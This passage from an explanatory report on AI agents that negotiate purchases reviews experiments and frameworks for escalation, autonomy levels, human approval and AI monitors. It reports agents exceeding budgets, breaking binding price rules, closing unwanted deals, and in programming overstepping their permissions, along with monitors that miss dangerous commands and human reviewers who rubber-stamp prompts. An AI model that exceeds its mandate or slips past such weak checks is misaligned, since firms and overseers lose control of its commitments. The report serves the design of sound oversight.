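| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets rather than end without a deal, but only when the budget was below the retail price. Others kept haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

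In the supply-chain test, Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money. When GPT-4o-mini, which looks like the most careful buyer in the table, bargained with a copy of itself, one side or the other accepted such a contract in 36% of negotiations. This limit was probably harder to follow than a budget, which an agent can compare directly with the price. The buyer's agent had to estimate how many units it would sell, multiply that by the retail price, and compare the result with the total payment.

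The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, but the seller didn't. Actual demand could still vary, so the buyer had to allow for unsold stock. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its production cost, even though that loss was much simpler to calculate. Many of the agents sounded confident as they made these mistakes.

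More capable models almost never accepted loss-making contracts. The three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, accepted none when they bargained with copies of themselves, and the middle tier accepted them in 0.6% of negotiations. The rate for the three baseline models was 19.2%, nearly all of it from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason before answering. The third, Gemini-2.5-Flash, does reason and had a rate of 2.9%. The two worst models were also the oldest, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Still, reasoning could plausibly help more with this kind of arithmetic than it did with echoing, since Gemini-2.5-Flash usually avoided losses despite being very bad at keeping to its role.

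The 2026 models that Zhang and colleagues tested were also good at walking away when no price could satisfy both sides' limits. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in that situation, and the thirteenth, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 0.17% of cases. But Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.1 broke a binding rule of the negotiation, such as their own price limit, in 1% to 2% of all cases. That rate would matter more to a firm that closes thousands of deals a month than to one that closes ten.

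These tests probably make agents look worse than they would in a well-run company, because Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that a firm might use. They conclude that weaker models need an automatic profit check. But the tests also made the work easier, since the agents received the profit formulas and had only two terms to settle. A real buying agent may have to find the figures in a spreadsheet that may contain errors.

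### Why closed deals and satisfied principals can mislead

In the echoing experiments, 93% of the runs ended in a completed transaction. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those runs, so a manager with a report of completed transactions would have seen each case of echoing as a success. When each model in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% of the negotiations ended in agreement, including 138 in which somebody agreed to lose money.

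An agent can close deals easily by giving things away. Zhang and colleagues included a simple program that moved 30% of the way to its limit with every new offer. It closed 99.9% of possible deals and won 39% of the available gain. No AI model closed more deals, but Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the same share and won 52% of the gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer and won 69%. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern among sellers, where GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model closed more deals than average but earned thin margins. A manager who rewards a high deal rate could end up choosing the agent that gives away the most.

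An agent may close a deal its principal did not want. In *Project Deal*, one agent, relying only on a short interview, bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He had no chance to object before the deal closed.

Asking the principal afterwards is better than counting deals, but in *Project Deal* the answers didn't reveal who had the weaker agent. Employees rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals made by agents running Haiku, the weaker model, averaged 4.06. Employees were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

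The survey also asked employees to rank their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so this doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference. Still, many were happier with the weaker agent's results, perhaps because they cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

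An employee whose agent sold a bike for $38 had no reason to think that another agent would have got $65. Similarly, the suppliers who said they preferred Walmart's chatbot to a human negotiator may have found it quick and polite, but their preference is weak evidence that they got good terms.

A purchasing manager can judge a deal better than someone selling an old bike, because a firm often has past prices and rival quotes to compare. The researchers in the simulations could go further and calculate exactly what each agent had failed to win, because they knew both sides' limits. In the order for 50,000 cartons, the food company's agent agreed to pay €20,500, while the supplier would have accepted as little as €18,500. The purchasing manager would see a deal €500 under the limit, with delivery on time, and might be pleased. The food company's records would not show that a better negotiator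 might have saved another €2,000.

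## Which decisions should come back to a person?

A firm can settle most decisions before its agent starts work by telling it what to aim for and where to stop. A person should then decide matters where a check is likely to save more than it costs, and a few others where a mistake would be hard to undo or would hurt someone outside the firm. This division is easier to manage within one company than between two. Salesforce has proposed putting a joint question to both principals when their agents get stuck. The proposal is untested, but it would probably work better for questions of fact than for prices.

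### What the firm settles beforehand

In the carton example, the purchasing manager gave the buying agent only limits, such as a top price of €0.42 a carton. An agent can't use limits alone to decide which of two acceptable deals is better. Limits can also weaken its bargaining, since the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested haggled less when they had more to spend. The manager should add an objective, such as a target price of €0.39.

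The agent also needs to know which trade-offs the firm would accept. Suppose the manager values each day of earlier delivery at €50, and the supplier offers either €0.40 a unit with delivery in 28 days or €0.39 with delivery in 30. The faster delivery costs €500 more and saves time worth €100, so the agent should take the slower one. Without the €50 figure, the agent would have to guess which offer the firm prefers.

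Hard limits work differently, because no saving makes up for breaking one. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) adds that a person shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have. Under that rule, a manager who may sign for €25,000 can't authorise an agent to spend €50,000. The authority should also expire. A permission can otherwise stay valid long after the buyer's wishes have changed, as Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the fintech company Chargebacks911, points out in *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* (Help Net Security).

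IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and for purchases above an amount the user chooses. The food company might require approval for the first order from a new supplier, any clause that limits the supplier's liability, and any disclosure of its own product plans.

IMDA also counts a contract or sale as hard to reverse, because it can trigger further obligations. Read literally, this would send every order for cartons back to the manager. Walmart evidently doesn't handle its replenishment deals that way. A firm has to specify which contracts are large or unusual enough to need a person's approval, because a general warning about irreversible actions doesn't separate them from routine orders.

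### Scripts and boundaries

A firm can script what the agent asks, when it makes a counteroffer and how much it changes its offer. Or the firm can set boundaries and let the agent decide how to reach a deal.

A script makes the agent's behaviour easier to test and audit, because the same situation should produce the same steps. An AI model alone doesn't guarantee this. A Salesforce guide for developers warns that a model may respond differently to identical requests, and that telling it to "always run" a step is only "a suggestion". The company's newer software, generally available since February 2026, lets developers write such steps as ordinary code. In its example of a bank transfer, the code hides the transfer function from the model until it has validated the accounts and the amount. IMDA also prefers a control that blocks an action over an instruction that forbids it.

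Scripts are a problem because counterparties don't follow them. Few script writers would have planned for a supplier that offers €0.39 in return for a two-year commitment. Salesforce argues elsewhere that "boundaries scale better than scripts", and compares agents to surgeons, who work within standards of care without a script for each patient. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, suggest treating a procurement agent as an outside service provider, whose client sets the outcome, the constraints and the exceptions to escalate, and leaves the method to the provider.

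The surgeon comparison is too generous to the agents. Surgeons train for years and can lose their licences, while the agents in the bargaining experiments gave money away because the other side sounded friendly. Salesforce itself may have become more cautious. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* relays a report that the company was moving its Agentforce product towards simple rules, partly because models ignored specific instructions. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* says Salesforce called this an oversimplification.

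Firms can use different approaches for different decisions. For the cartons, code could reject any order above €21,000 whatever the agent writes, while the agent decides which offers to make below that limit. A repeat order under a standing contract might need little more than a script, but a first contract with a new supplier needs much more judgment, some of it from a person.

Even a limit set in code can fail if it applies only to single transactions. In Salesforce's bank example, a customer who asks to transfer more than the limit may split the sum into several transfers. A buying agent could do the same with two orders of €15,000, each within its mandate. The firm would also need a limit on the total for the month.

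### Five possible roles for the purchasing manager

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. The paper's five levels apply to the carton order as follows.

| Level | The person's role | What happens with the cartons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The manager runs the purchase and asks the agent for help, such as a comparison of quotes |
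| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the manager can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the talks but asks the manager for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent bargains alone and returns only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent closes the deal alone, while the manager can read the log and use an emergency off switch |

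The food company's agent is at level 4. It might bring the manager the two-year offer as a finished proposal to accept or reject. A level 3 agent would be more likely to ask what a two-year price is worth to the firm. At level 5 the manager would have no say. The off switch also gives less protection between firms than inside one, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel an order it has already agreed with another firm.

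Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A firm can keep a very capable agent at level 1. It can also set different levels for different tasks, in which case a single level would not describe the whole agent. For example, an agent might search for suppliers at level 5, settle prices at level 4 and leave liability clauses to a person at level 1.

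*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. IMDA condenses Feng's scale to four degrees of human involvement and separately rates what the agent can access and change. The second rating matters a lot because an agent that reads supplier catalogues unsupervised is probably less dangerous than one that signs contracts with occasional human approval.

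*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, based on what the agent can bring about by itself. At level A2, the agent needs approval for every consequential action. At A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also pass limited authority to other agents. The buying agent would be at A3, or at A4 if it could appoint another agent to arrange the haulage.

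Feng and colleagues propose a test of how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the target success rate, a person begins to approve or reject its actions, then to advise it, and so on until the agent reaches the target. A firm could run this test on its past purchases. Feng and colleagues only sketch the test, and they also only sketch their proposal that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

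### When does a review pay for itself?

Prior approval takes up someone's time and delays the deal, so a firm needs some way to decide when it is worth having. Let p be the chance that a deal is bad, L the loss if it is, d the chance that a reviewer catches a bad deal, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. Without a review, the firm expects to lose p × L. With one, it expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L and pays c. Review therefore pays when

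**p × d × L > c**

Suppose 2% of deals are bad (p), a reviewer catches 60% of those (d), and each review costs €40 (c). Review then saves money on average if a bad deal would cost the firm more than c / (p × d), which is about €3,330.

L is the loss, which can be far smaller than the price. If the agent orders cartons that don't fit the product, the food company might lose the whole €20,500, and a review is worth €246 on average. If the agent pays €500 too much, a review is worth €6. The reviewer would also find the overpayment harder to spot. A firm can work out p × d × L for each kind of mistake and compare the total with c.

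*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule, in which the agent escalates when its chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of a person's time. The rule assumes the person's answer is correct, so d is 1, which would lower the threshold in the illustration to €2,000. With a reviewer who catches only one bad deal in ten, the threshold would rise to €20,000, so the firm needs to estimate how often its reviewers catch bad deals.

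Reviewers can also do harm. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model, and accounts for the chance that the stronger model gets it right. If the buying agent gets 98% of deals right and its replacement gets 97%, handing over makes things worse, however much a bad deal would lose the firm. The simple rule misses this because it assumes a reviewer never turns down a good deal. If a manager sometimes does, the firm should subtract the cost of those lost deals from the benefit of the review.

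The chance of a bad deal is the hardest number to get. A firm can estimate it by auditing past deals, but asking the agent how sure it is works poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act or escalate. The models were told how accurate a simple prediction would be in each case. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Switching from one model to the other could therefore greatly change managers' workload even if the firm kept the same rules.

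Without the note, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined. Stating the costs of errors and escalations helped, at least when the model also reasoned more. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, an agent should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases at first, and in 87% with the cost information and more reasoning. The researchers also trained a Qwen model to do the calculation. It was almost perfect when it had an accuracy figure and right about 84% of the time when it didn't, so the arithmetic seems much easier for models than estimating the accuracy. None of these tasks was a negotiation, where an agent would also have to judge the other side.

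A review can also hold up other agents, because several may be waiting for the same manager. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase and lack one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can ask the manager or search old orders. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old orders contain the answer and, if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask the manager.

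When an agent should ask the manager depends on the other agents, since a question it could have answered itself may hold up one that only the manager can answer. Asking early may also help if the agent has other work to do while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. Wang and colleagues account for the manager's time more realistically than the simple rule does, but they assume that the manager's answers are always correct.

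### What the rule misses

The rule uses only averages. A 2% chance of losing €20,000 and a 0.002% chance of losing €20 million both come to an expected loss of €400, but the food company might not survive the second. If an act is also irreversible, prior approval is the last chance to prevent the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore tells agents to escalate if they are unsure, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a set limit.

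The guide counts all purchases as irreversible, which raises the same problem as IMDA's advice. A firm could do better by making its purchases easier to reverse. If the supplier lets the food company cancel for free within 24 hours, the agent can place the order without waiting and the manager can check it the next morning.

Many small errors can have one cause. Suppose a firm places 2,000 orders a month, and a software update has a 2% chance of adding €10 to every one. Checking a single order is worth €0.12 if it corrects only that order. But checking the first order after the update also protects nearly all the others, so it is worth about €240. The firm should therefore sample small orders, especially after it changes something, even though no single order is worth reviewing on its own.

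Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, sorts requests to its IT department into three groups. An agent handles the easily reversible 60%, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos scored each type of request on its severity, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Because these tasks are internal, the company can usually undo a mistake without asking anyone else. Fewer decisions between firms would therefore belong in the first group.

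The rule also counts only the firm's own losses. IMDA lists biased vendor selection among the risks of agents. If a buying agent unfairly ignores small suppliers, those suppliers lose orders, but the buyer may lose nothing and never notice. A firm that sets L to zero in such cases would never review them under the rule, so it has to reserve them for a person, or at least audit them, on other grounds.

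### Salesforce's six requirements

All this concerns one firm and its own agent. In *The A2A Semantic Layer*, Salesforce lists what it thinks negotiation between different firms' agents would require. The company sells AI agents and says it plans to build the solutions into its products, so it has a commercial interest in how the problems are described as well as in how they are solved.

| Requirement | The problem | The proposed solution |
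| --- | --- | --- |
| Several objectives | Agents argue about price and miss useful trades | Methods for exploring trade-offs |
| Standard language | One agent means "firm price" as final, and the other takes it as an opening bid | Message formats with definitions by industry experts |
| Trust and verification | An agent claims a credential it doesn't have | Tamper-proof digital credentials |
| Fairness and safety | An agent invents a deadline or asks prying questions | Checks that run during the negotiation |
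| Explanation and oversight | Nobody can say why an agent accepted a three-year contract | Structured decision logs |
| Escalation | Both agents lack the information to go on | One request to both principals |

Most of what the right-hand column lists is still only planned. Salesforce has run tests on echoing, and there is already a protocol for exchanging messages between agents. Salesforce also describes a pilot called Connected Agents, but those agents cooperate inside one organisation. Salesforce's code-based limits could do part of the fourth job for one firm's agent, but they would not control what the other firm's agent says.

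The first solution is also somewhat doubtful, because stating trade-offs before each offer didn't lead to better agreements in tests by Cosentino and colleagues. A better method for exploring trade-offs might still work.

Decision logs look more useful. Salesforce wants them to record which concessions an agent considered, how it weighed them, and what information it shared or withheld. The logs would also produce proposals that a person can check before the agent acts. For the cartons, an entry might record that the agent declined €0.39 because the commitment was for two years, while the messages might show only that it refused. An auditor who found twenty such entries could ask whether the 12-month limit was costing the firm money.

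The reasons an agent logs may not be what drove its decision, so a firm should also have ordinary code record facts such as each offer and the limits in force at the time. The log must stay private while the firms are bargaining because it contains the price limit.

### One question for two principals

Ordinary escalation is fairly simple software. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the system suspends the agent, sends the decision to someone with more authority and resumes when the answer arrives. The paper's example has one originating principal, whose risk limit determines when to escalate. Coordinated escalation involves two principals, who have different limits and different reasons to want a deal.

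A joint question could work well for matters of fact. Suppose the supplier offers two coatings for the cartons, and neither agent knows which one suits the food or whether the factory can apply it in time. The purchasing manager knows the product and the supplier's planner knows the factory, so asking them together would get both answers in one round and reveal very little. But the agents have to notice that something is missing. In the coffee order, where one firm meant bags and the other crates, neither agent saw a reason to ask.

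Price is much harder. When the supplier won't go below €0.43, a request that presents both sides' perspectives might tell the supplier that the food company's limit is €0.42 and its warehouse is empty. The supplier would then have good reason to hold out for more. Even a request without reasons reveals something, because escalating at €0.43 instead of walking away suggests that the firm might pay that price. Over many orders, the supplier could roughly work out the limit. Kossmann warns more generally that small signals exchanged repeatedly between agents can reveal a firm's purchasing strategy.

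A firm could reduce the leak by splitting the request in two. A shared part would show both managers the latest offers and the term in dispute, which both sides already know. Each agent would also send its own manager a private note with the limit, the alternatives and a recommendation. Ordinary code should copy the offers into the shared part, because an agent writing that part could slant the question. An echoing agent would be worse, since it might put the supplier's case to both managers.

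Two firms have no common boss to settle a disagreement between them. Coordinated escalation therefore differs from the emergency room to which Salesforce compares it, where doctors who share a patient can bring in a specialist to decide what is beyond their expertise. If the purchasing manager won't pay more than €0.42 and the supplier's manager insists on €0.43, there is no deal, which is acceptable before either firm has committed itself. Under a standing contract that obliges them to keep trading, they would need a procedure for disputes, which Salesforce doesn't propose.

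The firms also need a rule for when only one manager replies. The safest rule is probably to treat silence as a no and have every offer lapse at a stated time. Otherwise, the supplier's manager might accept a price of €0.42 on Friday and the purchasing manager confirm it on Monday, after the supplier has sold the factory time to someone else.

Finally, an agent might request a joint escalation as a tactic. If the buying agent is holding firm at €0.41, the supplier may hope to get a higher price from a busy manager who wants to settle the question quickly. The food company should be able to refuse the request and let its agent keep bargaining.

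## Can people keep up with what their agents do?

People can keep up with only part of what their agents do. Nobody can read everything that a busy firm's agents write, and people who approve one action after another let many bad ones through. Experts seem to do better when they check work from their own field, though they too can follow a machine that is wrong. A firm can help its reviewers by giving them fewer actions to approve, using other AI models to screen deals, and auditing at random. These methods are better at finding repeated mistakes than at stopping a single expensive one.

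If a firm's agents complete 2,000 negotiations a month with 12 messages each, reading all 24,000 messages at a minute each would take 400 hours. That is full-time work for two or three people, who could instead do some of the negotiating themselves. Reading only the final terms, at two minutes a deal, would still take 67 hours and would miss a lot, because an agent that revealed its price limit in the fourth message can still end up with terms that look ordinary.

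### What programmers do with permission prompts

Most of the data on how people supervise agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

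Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks these users have switched from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they intervened at the right moments, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Across the company's wider business, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

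Users approve nearly all the permission prompts they get. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%, and its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate could just mean that people are approving the right things.

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research firm run sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. An AI check built by Anthropic blocked 89% of the same commands.

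Anthropic was about to make that check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial setting where a wrong click had no consequences for them, so programmers protecting their own work would probably do better than 13.6%. The drop during the session is harder to dismiss, since the setting was just as artificial at the start as at the end.

### Reviewers outside programming

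Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent as it took 18 actions in a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action approved 40% of those seven. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, because 88% of the group accepted an unrequested call to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But about a third also approved the lounge pass. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation with only 18 prompts, and people seem to find it hard to refuse something that looks helpful.

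Another group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for matters such as spending money or deleting files. It did worse, letting through 60% of the unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. The result is still a warning to firms that reserve many matters for a person in their agents' mandates, because doing so protects a firm only if that person checks those matters properly.

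Mistakes that take some checking to find are even harder to catch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. The person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the person believed the log.

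The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With groups this small, the size of these effects is very uncertain, so the reasons people gave may be more useful. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and a purchasing manager could easily think the same after reading a tidy negotiation log.

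Experienced people also take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that some treated a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. For a purchasing manager, the equivalent would be to treat any price under the limit as a good one.

### Do experts do better?

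Medicine has the most relevant experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

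| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when it was wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI, although correct advice helped them a great deal.

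Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Several experiments that found this bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The four that didn't find it all used experts on tasks from their own work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. The cardiologists caught most of them and made fewer errors overall with the model's help.

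The radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that an invented detail can be checked against the patient's file, while rating a mammogram takes judgment, which a suggestion can sway before the radiologist has formed a view. If so, a purchasing manager should be fairly good at noticing a wrong delivery address and much worse at noticing a mediocre price.

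### What carries over to purchasing

Purchasing managers have some advantages over the people in the prompt tests. They know the goods, they answer for the budget, and they approve whole deals instead of single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some users probably rejected plans without mistakes because they wanted something different, but the difference still suggests that people pay attention when there is something substantial to decide.

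In other ways purchasing is harder to oversee. Anthropic points out that programmers can test and compare an agent's work before they release it, while in some other fields checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A purchasing manager also can't run a test to find out what terms the supplier would have accepted. There is little direct evidence about buyers, because software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample and no other field for more than a few per cent.

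Letting an agent run and stepping in when needed is also poorly suited to agents that deal with each other. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. But two agents could finish a 12-message negotiation before a person has read the third message, and by then the firm may have a contract that it can't cancel without the other party's agreement.

### Out of practice, and still to blame

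In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". An operator who hands routine work to a machine gets less practice, yet has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the difficult cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. A purchasing manager who hasn't haggled over packaging for two years would struggle to judge whether €0.43 a carton is reasonable when the agent asks.

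Junior staff may never learn the skills they need to oversee agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for handing work to agents, notes that people learn many jobs by repeating small, narrow tasks, and that firms are likely to automate those tasks first. A buyer who has never negotiated a small order may have little idea what a large one should cost.

How much skill buyers lose is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws much of its evidence from older kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The loss depends on what the agent replaces. Most of the small suppliers that Walmart's chatbot first dealt with had previously received a standard contract, so the chatbot took little practice away from Walmart's buyers.

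A person can also be in the process mainly to take the blame. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a manager has to approve 2,000 deals a month on top of her other work, and can't see the messages the agents exchanged. If one deal goes badly wrong, she will be on record as having approved it. The firm will appear to have had human oversight, and may have met a legal duty to provide it, but she had no realistic chance of preventing the loss.

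A firm's records may not show whether an approver did her job. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, observes that when a log contains only "accept" or "reject", a careful review looks the same as a rubber stamp. The charge that approvers are scapegoats seems fair where they lack the time, information or authority to refuse. A firm can check this by looking at how long its approvers take, how often they refuse and what happens to them when they do.

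### Fewer approvals, better prepared

Anthropic's test supports sending people fewer decisions, since people caught less as the prompts piled up, but a smaller number isn't enough by itself. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. These people still let 46% of the unrequested actions through, no better than the 40% among people who saw all 18 prompts.

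How the firm presents a decision may matter more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the machine's, and that they give a reason whether they agree or disagree. For the cartons, the manager could use recent invoices to write down the price she expects before the software shows her the agent's deal. If she expected €0.39 and the agent agreed to €0.41, she has a reason to ask why.

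Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) supports deciding first. It also shows that explanations from an AI can make people rely on it too much, unless checking the answer is much easier than working it out. The firm should therefore show the manager the old invoices and rival quotes, which she can compare quickly, before any explanation of why the agent recommends the deal.

Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A system in which approving takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form is therefore likely to lead people to approve actions they should reject.

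All this takes time, so a firm has to save it for the deals that need it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests letting low-stakes work run without interruption and asking for a written justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Mitchell and colleagues say firms should rotate reviewers and train them to recognise their own fatigue.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch flawed deals by mixing some in with the real ones and blocking the planted deals from going through. The result could change which reviews are worth having. If reviewers catch 13.6% of bad deals instead of 60%, the €40 review in the earlier example is worth paying for only if a bad deal would cost more than about €14,700. The firm should tell reviewers that it plants flawed deals, which might make them more attentive.

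To keep people skilled, *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests sometimes giving them tasks that an agent could have done. If a firm with four buyers gave them 2% of its 2,000 monthly deals, each buyer would negotiate ten. At an hour each, the deals would take 40 hours in total, a tenth of the time needed to read every message. If the firm chose the deals at random, it could also compare its buyers' prices with its agents' to see who negotiates better, which is hard to tell from the agents' logs alone. But ten routine orders a month may not prepare anyone for a rare, complicated dispute.

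### AI monitors that read everything

An AI monitor can read all 24,000 messages without tiring and pass the suspicious deals to a person. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 deals are bad, and the monitor flags 16 of them along with 2% of the good ones. The manager then has 56 deals to examine. At 15 minutes each, they take her 14 hours instead of 400. More than a quarter of the flagged deals are bad, compared with one in 100 before, so she has good reason to look closely. If she recognises 60% of the 16 bad deals flagged, the firm stops about ten of the 20.

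Anthropic's results suggest that such a monitor is realistic, at least for programming. Its check blocked 89% of the planted commands and did equally well late in a session. But because the researchers planted the commands, the test doesn't show how well a model catches the kinds of mistakes it would make itself. Anthropic also tried an earlier version on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped. The check missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use.

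In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A purchasing monitor could make the same mistake by treating a manager's approval of a two-year contract last month as permission for another one today.

The monitor may also share the agent's blind spots. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a medical study, warns that an AI system evaluating another may make correlated errors and that AI judges may favour their own kind of output. If an agent mistakes a friendly supplier's price for a fair one, a monitor built on the same model may well make the same mistake. A model from another provider might help, but the choice of model would matter a lot. In the echoing experiments, some judge models reported far more cases than others in the same conversations.

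People don't necessarily catch what a monitor misses. Anthropic's figures imply that its check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those (5%), compared with nearly 15% of the commands that the check blocked. The commands that got past the check may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an AI check is better than constant approvals but stresses that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For a buying agent, this is another reason to enforce the spending limit in ordinary code.

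### What a random audit finds

A monitor's misses stay hidden unless someone also checks deals that it considered fine. Suppose the firm examines a random 5% of its 2,000 deals after they close, which is about 100 a month. Each of the 20 bad deals has a 95% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, so the chance of finding at least one is

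**1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%**

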